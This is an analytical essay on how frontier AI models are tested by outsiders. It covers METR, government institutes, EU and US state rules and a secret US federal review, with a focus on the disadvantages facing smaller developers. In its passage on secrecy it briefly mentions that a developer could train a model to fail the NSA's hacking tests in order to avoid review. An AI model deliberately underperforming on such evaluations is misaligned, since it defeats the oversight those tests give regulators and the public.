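
Developers also announce their testing arrangements themselves. Five days before METR's October review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic presented this as a form of public accountability. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders would examine the confidential material and share their conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

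A small company with an untested model cannot make an announcement like this. Readers learn from it who will test the model, but they have to wait for the results.

Leicht argues that people will come to suspect testers of helping developers with publicity, because alarming results can make a product look powerful. People may also stop heeding testers' warnings if developers release one alarming model after another and no disaster follows. Leicht proposes that evaluations end with a clear recommendation, ranging from release without limits to no release at all, so that people can later check who was right.

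Publishing only favourable reports can mislead buyers even when every tester is honest. Suppose that 80% of models are safe, that safe models always pass and that unsafe ones pass 10% of the time. A single pass then means a 98% chance that the model is safe. If the developer instead hires five testers, whose errors are independent, and publishes only a favourable report, an unsafe model will pass at least one test 41% of the time. The published pass then means a 91% chance that the model is safe, so a buyer who thinks there was only one test will be overconfident. A large developer can easily afford five testers, while a smaller one may struggle to pay for one.

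Developers would find it harder to select favourable testers if they always named the ones they used. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that system cards sometimes leave out testers' names, which also makes it harder for other companies to approach the same testers. The proposal calls for standard terms that would stop companies from looking for a friendly auditor, and for a public body to supervise the auditors.

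Some critics think even METR, the best-known tester, is too friendly to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, called its arrangement with Anthropic a fig leaf. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded testers to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees to watch a company with thousands. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies.

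The objections about authority and staff are hard to answer, and they apply to every voluntary arrangement described so far. The charge of friendliness is easier to check against METR's published reviews. Its May review found Anthropic's case inadequate, and its October review, published a month after Gyges's essay, was more critical. Close ties may have softened these reviews in ways outsiders cannot see, but METR still published findings that embarrassed the company.

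Another reply, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), is that outside testers should publish their methods and as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge whether a tester had done a good job, and companies would find it much harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would have to trust the tester's honesty about what it saw, but not its judgement. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

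Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the limits of this approach. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But readers had to rely mostly on METR's reputation to judge whether the conclusions were right.

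A smaller developer that hires a little-known firm cannot ask buyers to rely on reputation, so it needs Cotra's kind of openness more than Anthropic does. Openness may also be easier for it, especially if it publishes its weights. The testing firm could release its methods, its scores and any tasks that would not help an attacker, and a doubtful buyer could then download the model and run it on those tasks.

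## Whether existing access makes legal compliance easier

If a law requires outside testing, a developer that already works with METR or a government institute may comply easily, while its rivals still have to find a tester. A developer without an outside test can look for customers who don't ask for one, but it can't avoid the law without leaving the market.

A law can require an outside test, require developers to disclose whether they had one, or reward those that did. Only the first forces a developer to find a tester. A developer can comply with a disclosure rule by reporting that nobody outside the company tested its model, although customers may not like that. A reward doesn't directly penalize a developer that had no outside test, but it gives an advantage to rivals that had one.

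| Rules | Require an outside test of the model? | Require disclosure of one? | Reward one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | Indirectly, because similar later models can skip it |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, from large developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, from large developers | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | No, but it requires an annual audit from 2028 | Yes, from large developers | No |

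### The European duty to use outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning the models are powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these companies a way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way. The code's safety chapter is relevant only to the "small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission.

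A signatory has to test its own models and get outsiders to test them for each systemic risk. These risks always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The outsiders need expertise in the risk and experience testing models. The signatory has to give them adequate access, information, time and computing power.

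A signatory can skip the outside test for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The new model must not score materially higher on simple benchmarks for that risk, and the signatory must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the danger. If the earlier model scored 60 on a hacking benchmark and 70 on a biology one, a new model that scores 55 and 80 might need an outside test for biology but not for hacking.

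This exception favours developers that already have models on the market. Under the code, a company counts as knowing enough about its own earlier models to use them for comparison. To use another company's model, it would need that model's parameters and everything else a full risk assessment requires. A newcomer could download an open-weight model, but it would probably lack details of the training data. But the exception is little help with a large developer's best new model, since that model will usually score higher than the last one.

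The code also allows a signatory to go without a tester if it searched early, for example by holding a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The signatory must justify this to the AI Office, the EU body that assesses compliance, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. That could mean adding safeguards or limiting the release.

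The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which covers eight developers, summarises this condition as "reasonable efforts". The code sets no price above which a developer may stop looking for a tester, so it is unclear whether a small company could reject the only qualified one as too expensive. A company with several regular testers would find this exception much harder to use. Anthropic, for instance, could hardly withhold a model from one tester and then tell the AI Office that no tester was available.

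The code lets small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", write less detailed reports and put fewer people formally in charge of risk. It does not exempt them from outside testing. They can contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources", but the code does not oblige the Office to find them a tester.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. They must publish the criteria for choosing those evaluators, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Publishing a model's weights is one accepted way to give access, so an open-weight developer can meet much of this duty at almost no cost.

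### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither requires an outside test. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

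A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which it can do in a system card. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and need not mention outside tests. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost identical wording.

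A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch". A large developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider was involved, provided this was true and its framework had not promised otherwise. California and New York both require large developers to follow their own frameworks. In New York, the penalty for breaking one is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

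Companies can reduce this danger by promising little. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which provide for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for them "when available and feasible". With such wording, a developer that lost its tester would probably not break the law. A company with reliable testers could safely make a firmer promise, which might impress customers, but neither law rewards it for doing so.

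Legislators in both states considered requiring audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that an earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits. A draft of SB 53 also required them, but only from 2030, so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis. New York's bill originally had a similar requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither state kept the requirement in its final law.

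### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, uses the same thresholds as California's and New York's. From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the act's most significant departure from the other two laws.

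The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. The developer must show auditors all the material they reasonably need, but can require them to read it on site and forbid them to take notes. The auditors' report covers any material deviations from the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A version of the bill from before final passage set a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to get the audit.

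This is an audit of a developer's compliance rather than a test of its model, and the two can produce different results. Suppose a framework commits a developer to giving each model a biology quiz and delaying release if the model scores above 80. A model scores 60, and the developer releases it. An auditor would find that the developer had kept its commitment. But a tester with access to a version without safeguards might find that the model could help someone make a weapon, an ability the quiz had failed to detect.

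Conversely, a company with a harmless model could fail part of its audit because it took 45 days to publish a major change to its framework, when the law allows 30. An auditor who reads internal records may also discover that the company ran five tests and reported only the best result, which a tester who only queries the model would probably miss. A developer with excellent model testers may therefore still need a different firm for its audit.

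### What the rules mean for three invented developers

Suppose that three companies sell their models in the EU and all three states, and that any of them with a systemic-risk model has signed the EU code. The large developer has $20 billion in revenue and trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The middle developer has $200 million in revenue and used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train its newest model. The fine-tuner downloads an open-weight model and trains it a little further for legal work.

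A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, the middle developer could have trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. It would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with a model of the same size.

| Rules | Large developer | Middle developer | Fine-tuner |
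|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Outside test for each systemic risk, unless an exception applies | The same, perhaps with help from the AI Office | Probably nothing |
| California | Publish a framework and disclose outside evaluators' involvement | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| New York | As in California, plus a share of the cost of running the law | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Illinois | As in New York, plus an annual audit from 2028 | Nothing | Probably nothing |

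The Californian and New York laws don't cover the fine-tuner because they count a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself used the threshold amount of computing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also lists companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models as outside New York's law. Illinois words its definition slightly differently, but light fine-tuning seems unlikely to meet it either. The EU code mentions "downstream modifiers" as companies that signatories should cooperate with. Other rules determine when such a company becomes responsible for a model of its own, so a firm that retrained a model heavily would need to check them.

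If the middle developer trained its next model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would become a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large frontier developer. It would have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It still wouldn't have to get an outside test or an audit, or write anything about either. New York's penalties for faulty documents and reports apply only to large developers.

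In Europe, the middle developer has the same duty to find outside evaluators as a company with a hundred times its revenue. It may not qualify for the AI Office's help, because its $200 million in revenue could make it too large to count as a small or mid-sized company. If this is its first model above the threshold, it may also have no earlier model to use for comparison.

The cost of having no regular tester depends partly on when a developer starts looking for one. If it waits until the model is finished, a 20-business-day call for testers and a 20-business-day test take eight weeks in total, compared with four weeks for a developer that already has a tester. If the new model would raise the middle developer's revenue by 10%, the four extra weeks would cost it about $1.5 million in sales. It could avoid most of that loss by searching while the model was still in training.

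Suppose also that testing costs $400,000 in fees and $100,000 in the developer's own staff time and computing. The total would be 0.25% of the middle developer's revenue and 0.0025% of the large developer's. But METR takes no money from AI companies, so if it did the large developer's testing, that developer would pay only the $100,000, or 0.0005% of its revenue. The middle developer would then spend 500 times as large a share of its revenue, with a factor of 100 due to its smaller size and a factor of five due to having to hire a firm. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that most of the disadvantage would remain even if every developer had to pay for its tests.

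### Whether existing tests count

A test by METR or a government institute could count as an independent external evaluation under the EU code. The code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation that does not depend on the signatory for money, operations or management and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. The code does not mention government institutes, but the definition does not seem to rule out the British or American one.

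It is less certain whether a particular test is good enough, because outside testers have sometimes had far less time than the code's 20 business days. A developer that offered the AI Office a rushed test by a famous evaluator might have a weaker case than one with a month-long test by an unknown but competent firm.

Existing testers may not cover every risk either. A developer that relied on METR and the American centre would probably still need another tester for harmful manipulation, because neither focuses on it. It would have to look for one much as the middle developer would, although its experience with other testers would help it draw up the contract.

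Secrecy could also make American government tests less useful for compliance in Europe. Signatories must normally give the AI Office an unredacted report on each model, but they may remove what national security law requires them to. If the American centre tested a model in a classified setting, the developer might be unable to tell the AI Office what the centre found. The developer would then need another test or have to rely on the evidence it could share.

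In California and New York, any outside test would presumably count towards the required disclosure about third-party evaluators, since neither law defines the term or sets a minimum standard for their work. A developer with testing agreements has more to report but saves no money, because a developer without them can truthfully state that no outside evaluators were involved. The agreements help a developer's reputation more than they help it meet its legal duties.

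Existing access arrangements would help least with the Illinois audit. The American centre's agreements cover model evaluation, and Britain's institute does not certify companies or systems. METR has the technical knowledge, but it would have to follow auditing standards and certify its results. An auditor could still use earlier tests as evidence that the company had carried out the assessments in its framework.

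An Illinois developer could follow federal requirements instead of the state's if a federal law, regulation or guidance document imposed equivalent rules and the state approved it. But the document would have to require independent audits, so taking part in the voluntary US review of new models would not be enough. California and New York have similar clauses, but only for incident reporting.

### Whether close ties disqualify a tester

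A tester's history with a developer makes it convenient to use again, but could also make it less independent. The EU code forbids dependence, but does not specify what share of a tester's income may come from one developer. It does not forbid a developer from paying a tester or using the same one repeatedly.

Smaller developers may find it easier to show that their evaluator is independent, because a testing firm relies less on their fees. Suppose a firm earns $5 million a year, with $4 million (80%) coming from a large developer and $400,000 (8%) from a mid-sized one. The firm could afford to lose the mid-sized developer but might collapse without the large one, so it is a more convincing independent evaluator for the mid-sized developer.

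METR avoids the problem of fees, but it accepts free use of companies' models. An AI Office official could ask whether METR could continue its work if one of the companies withdrew. The donations METR receives make financial dependence unlikely, but "operational" dependence is harder to judge, since nobody can study a company's unreleased models without its permission. An overly strict reading of the code would disqualify every evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation, which is very unlikely to be the intended meaning.

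Contracts that let a developer approve a tester's report, as OpenAI's did for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, are a bigger problem. Under the EU code, evaluators should reach their conclusions free from the developer's control and keep control over publishing them, subject to existing confidentiality obligations. A developer might have to renegotiate its contract before it could safely rely on the test in Europe. A smaller company writing its first contract could include compliant terms from the start.

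The Illinois act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it does not define "financial interest." The developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment does not depend on the results. A developer that had invested in a testing firm therefore could not hire it as its auditor, but one that was only a customer of the firm probably could. The auditor must also disclose the conflicts of interest of the people who did the audit, so friendships with the developer's staff might appear in the report without disqualifying anyone.

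### How much the thresholds and exceptions help

One objection to the compliance argument is that legislators have already exempted the companies it is supposed to protect. This is largely true in the United States. A stated aim of SB 53 is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and none of the three state laws requires a developer with less than $500 million in revenue to hire a tester or an auditor. The objection also holds for most fine-tuners in Europe and for any developer whose models stay well below the EU threshold.

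However, a company's revenue doesn't reliably indicate whether it has access to testers. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue would be exempt even if it had excellent relations with METR. Alibaba is far above the revenue threshold, but METR tested its Qwen models without its help. If Alibaba trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and offered it in Illinois, it would have to show confidential documents to an independent auditor, and might have trouble finding one that both it and the state would trust.

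A company that grows past the threshold has little time to prepare. For example, a frontier developer that earned $400 million in 2028 and $600 million in 2029 would become a large developer on 1 January 2030, and its duty to hire an auditor every year would begin 90 days later, on 1 April. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost it 0.33% of its revenue, compared with 0.01% for an older company earning $20 billion. The older company would also have been through two audits already and would know which records to keep.

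In Europe, the reply is weakest for the middle developer. If METR and every private firm turn it away, the exception for developers that cannot find a tester means it doesn't have to abandon its model. But it still has to search for a tester and justify not finding one, and it may have to add safeguards that a good test would have shown to be unnecessary. It also still lacks the evidence that its model is safe, which the large developer has.

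The thresholds may also change. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models could pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might then need new legislation. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier developer and large frontier developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the important decisions California still faces, and calls for the state to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. If California lowered the revenue threshold to $100 million and revived the audit requirement before more auditors were available, companies like the middle developer would compete with the largest ones for the same few auditors as soon as they trained a model above 10²⁶ operations.

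## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models

Anyone can read the European and state rules, though a smaller developer may find them hard to follow. Since August 2026, the US federal government has had a procedure for reviewing advanced models before release, but it has shown the text only to companies it selected. Other developers don't know what the review involves or how to get one.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

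President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns defending computer systems against hackers. Its third section gave three bodies 60 days to set up a review of AI models: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency that specialises in electronic spying; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult several White House officials and NIST, the parent of the centre that has testing agreements with five developers. The order does not mention the centre.

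The review starts with a "classified benchmarking process", secret tests of how good a model is at hacking. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model before everyone else. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

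The tests cover only hacking, so a model that is dangerous for some other reason could fall below the threshold. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, for example, scored about as well as the best models on laboratory procedures but well below them on hacking.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long they can have it before the public does. If they had it for another 30 days, customers would get it 60 days after the review began. The added delay might be shorter than that, since developers need some time for their own final tests anyway.

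The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, so a developer can legally skip the review. It also includes a clause, standard in executive orders, that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a small developer that asked for a review and got no answer could not use the order to demand one in court.

A large developer may not be able to refuse in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the expected standard, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, went further when quoted in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. She called the scheme a "soft compliance system" because a company would have no room to refuse once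 the White House decided that its model threatened national security.

The government had already shown that it could act without a company's consent. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department acted under export law, so the order's promise of a voluntary scheme did not apply.

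### From the preview to the redacted pages

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official acknowledged that the text was unclassified but added that this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to the *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that is suing the government for the text.

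The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review the framework. They were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may not have been finished. According to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Some may have been included, and there is no complete public list of who attended.

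Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) summarises what people briefed on the meetings told reporters about some of the framework's contents. The framework apparently covers closed-source models whose advanced abilities might threaten national security, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logged all access, and even the developer's employees could use it only under restrictions. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

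The restriction on employees could be harder on a small company than on a large one. A company developing several models can move its engineers to another project for a month, but a company with only one may have little else for them to do.

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Two weeks later, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had released 132 pages, with nearly everything of interest blacked out. The two sides then reached an agreement about the documents, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had still declined to produce key ones. The framework was therefore still unpublished in early November, three months after its completion.

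Members of Congress had no more success. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House before the August meeting to ask how it would evaluate models. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked officials in October how much the industry had influenced the framework. The redactions make that influence hard for outsiders to judge.

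### Whether it helps to have read the rules

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president in a letter to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that secrecy puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could distort the market, entrench those companies' models and let companies shape regulation to suit themselves.

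The signatories are mostly advocacy groups and think tanks, so their letter is an argument about smaller developers rather than testimony from them. Two sworn statements in the Protect Democracy case are closer to such testimony. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, Chavez (2026), an investor who founds AI companies, writes that "a secret regime structurally favors incumbents over new entrants". He argues that start-ups have no government-relations departments and cannot compete for a place on a list when nobody will tell them the criteria. Chavez had built companies under strict privacy laws and found the laws manageable because anyone could read them. Some of those companies existed only because the published rules had created a problem for them to solve.

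*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026) describes a "two-tier market" in which only the companies inside the framework know the rules. Rothrock's company, Legion, makes software for lawyers and lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June because of the export directive. The directive did not restrict a competing OpenAI model that reportedly had the same ability that had worried the government. Rothrock now has to decide whether to have some of Legion's few engineers build backups in case the government cuts off another model.

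These harms are real, but neither statement comes from a company competing with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the most capable models. Legion suffered as a customer of a large developer. It also lost access before the framework existed and under a different legal power, so publishing the framework might not have explained the loss.

If the largest developers could learn from the framework how to stay ahead, the smaller developers that do compete with them would lose most. But the largest developers may learn less from it than the coalition fears. The threshold is classified, so even the companies at the August meeting may not know whether a particular model is covered. The order does let officials share benchmark results with developers "as appropriate", and a company in regular contact with those officials is probably more likely to get its results.

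The clearest advantage for a company that has read the framework is that it presumably has a better idea of whom to ask about a model, when to ask and what a suitable high-security environment would require. A company that hasn't read it could ask the government, but in August 高 reported that the White House had not put any one department or official in charge of dealing with companies.

An example with invented numbers shows which developers would benefit most from an early answer. Suppose a developer intends to take part in the review if its model is covered. Preparing a secure environment costs $1 million. If the developer needs one and hasn't prepared it, the delay costs $5 million in lost sales. Without an early answer, the developer should prepare only if the chance that its model is covered is at least 20%. An early answer would let it spend the $1 million only if the model is covered.

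| Chance that the model is covered | Expected cost without an answer | Expected cost with an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 20% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 90% | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 |

Finding out whether the government wants to see a model is of little use to a developer that can already guess. OpenAI and Anthropic can safely assume that it wants to see their best models, and a company with a weak model can assume that it doesn't. A well-funded newcomer with a closed model near the threshold has the most to gain. For a company with $20 million in annual revenue, $800,000 is 4% of sales, while for one with $20 billion it is 0.004%.

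The companies at the preview may also have been able to change the rules, which would be a bigger advantage than reading them. But large companies don't all want the same rules. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early restrictions on open-weight models, and the framework reportedly exempts those models. It is unknown whether their lobbying caused the exemption, but if it did, it also helped small open-weight developers.

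### Whether the exemption is a benefit

The main evidence against the coalition's argument is that most smaller developers may have no review to prepare for. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who said it would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models. The coalition's letter came out a month later but does not discuss the exemption.

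The table shows how this would affect different companies if the reports are accurate.

| Company | Could the review cover its models? | Has it seen the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer of closed models, such as OpenAI | Yes, the most capable ones | Yes |
| Large developer of open-weight models, such as Nvidia | No | Yes |
| Smaller developer with a closed model near the threshold | Possibly | Probably not |
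| Smaller developer of open-weight models | No | Probably not |
| Company that builds products on other companies' models | No, but it could cover its suppliers' models | Probably not |

The coalition's complaint about secrecy is therefore strongest for smaller developers with very capable closed models. Few such companies exist, and the public record does not show whether any of them has asked to see the framework.

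Open-weight developers may even gain from the review, because it can slow their largest competitors. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed models in December. A 30-day delay to a closed model's release would remove about a third of a lead that size. An exempt developer would also not have to give the government its trade secrets or restrict its own engineers' access for a month.

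But an exempt developer cannot tell customers that the government reviewed its model before release. It may not be able to volunteer for a review either. According to 高, two people familiar with the August meeting said Trump's advisers had told companies that the government would not begin voluntary tests of open-weight models for now. The American centre could still test such a model separately, though it has often done so only after release.

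That loss matters most to a developer that wants government contracts or doesn't know whether its new model is safe to publish. Such a developer would benefit most from a voluntary review.

The exemption is harder to defend on security grounds, because the government has chosen to review the models whose release is easier to correct and to exempt those whose weights nobody can recall once downloaded. In principle, a developer could avoid the review by publishing its weights. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to escape a voluntary review, but the exemption would give an undecided developer one more reason to publish.

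Developers also cannot rely on an exemption they have never read. The advisers' "for now" suggests that the exemption could end, perhaps after the first open-weight model that worries the NSA. Developers left out of the preview might then learn about the change from the news, as they did with the exemption.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

The framework also creates inequality between organisations that use advanced models, because trusted partners get a model before their competitors do. The government has not published the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them.

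Some organisations get early access so that they can find and fix flaws in software before criminals get the model. Three weeks before the executive order, members of Congress urged the National Cyber Director to "expand controlled defensive access" for "trusted defenders" in a letter published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026). The order also aims to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better tools to protect themselves, including covered models where appropriate.

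But a model that finds software flaws can usually write software too, so early access has commercial value. Rothrock estimates that with the newest models, Legion can finish in days what would take weeks or months with the previous generation. During the June suspension, the government first restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations on an unpublished list. Legion was not on the list, and Rothrock still doesn't know how officials chose the organisations or whether any of Legion's competitors were among them.

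Ropes & Gray warned in June that the order could create a tiered system in which some companies regularly get the most capable models first. Protect Democracy adds that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners. This could undermine the scheme's purpose, because volunteers maintain much of the software that hospitals and banks depend on.

A smaller AI developer could lose business if a bank spends a month building its defences around a large developer's unreleased model, because the bank then has less reason to try the smaller developer's model. The government would have unintentionally helped the large developer win a customer.

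### What needs to stay secret

There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train their models on them, and high scores would no longer be good evidence of hacking ability. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could train its model to fail. The tasks might also reveal software weaknesses or attack methods that only the NSA knows about. Publishing the threshold alone would be less risky, but it would still show foreign governments what level of ability worries the United States and help developers aim just below it.

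These reasons do not apply to most of the framework. For example, a spy would gain little from a rule that a developer should contact a certain office two months before release. The executive order classifies only the benchmarking process, and Protect Democracy is not asking for the benchmarks or the threshold. The coalition also accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts.

Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is a harder question, because thieves and foreign intelligence services would like to know which organisations have an unreleased model that is good at hacking. The government could keep the names secret but publish the criteria, so that an organisation could tell whether it qualified.

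The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends publishing such criteria. NIST would write them in consultation with the NSA and CISA, and base them on what an organisation does. Even a small firm might then qualify because it maintains software for water companies. The proposal would not reveal which companies were already partners, but it would help Legion and others judge whether it was worth applying.

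The federation is also concerned that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, assess models independently. These centres already have secure facilities and experience with classified work. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

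This would let someone check the secret tests without making them public. It could also bring in staff, who are needed because CISA has lost a third of its workforce, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. But the assessors would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them. Another layer of assessment would also take time and money, although the federation thinks the cost would be manageable.

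Neither proposal would entitle a smaller developer to a review. The developer could not buy an equivalent review either, because no private firm can reproduce a secret test. A firm could put a model through a very demanding hacking simulation and report exactly what the model achieved, but only the government could say whether it was above the NSA's threshold. The framework presumably explains how to ask the government, but smaller developers have not been allowed to read it.

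## How a smaller developer can get tested

A smaller developer that cannot get into the federal review can still ask a government institute or a non-profit to test its model, or hire a private firm. It can also release the model and hope somebody tests it, or run public tests itself and have an outsider check the results.

| Route | Who offers it | What the developer needs | Price | What the tester can usually see |
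|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The American centre, AISI | A model the institute wants to examine | No fee reported | Often a version without safeguards, before release |
| Non-profit | METR, SecureBio | A model that interests the tester | METR takes no payment | Whatever the two sides agree |
| Paid evaluator | Firms such as Irregular and EquiStamp | Money, and a firm with free staff | Negotiated privately | Whatever the developer will show |
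| Release and wait | Any tester | Luck, or a model strong enough to worry people | Free to the developer | The weights, or the public version |
| Public tests with an outside check | MLCommons, or a firm that reruns the developer's tests | A working connection to the model | Tens to hundreds of dollars in computing for many models in early 2025, plus any fee for the check | Usually only the model's answers |

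### Asking for a free test

Any developer can write to the American centre or to AISI, but neither has publicly announced an agreement with a smaller one. Since both institutes seem to choose models partly by risk, the most persuasive application would show that the model might be dangerous. It could include high scores on a hacking or biology benchmark, a planned date for publishing the weights and an offer of a version without safeguards. Most companies would probably be reluctant to put that in writing. Testing would also take up the developer's staff time, even if the institute charged nothing.

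A developer cannot pay METR for a test, and METR refuses even donations that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct. But METR uses its free access to models for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a large developer can help with all of that work by offering access. A smaller developer can also offer free access, but METR's engineers have less use for a weaker model.

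However, a public body can pay METR, which gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. The Office could in principle pay for tests too, perhaps for companies that have looked for an evaluator and found none, but the existing contract is for technical assistance.

A developer that METR turns down may still be able to use its methods. According to the older post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR aimed to build test procedures that a government, a company's own team or another outside tester could use. The developer could hire a firm to follow one of these. The firm would need skilled staff to get the best performance out of the model, and it could not put METR's name on the result.

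### Hiring a tester

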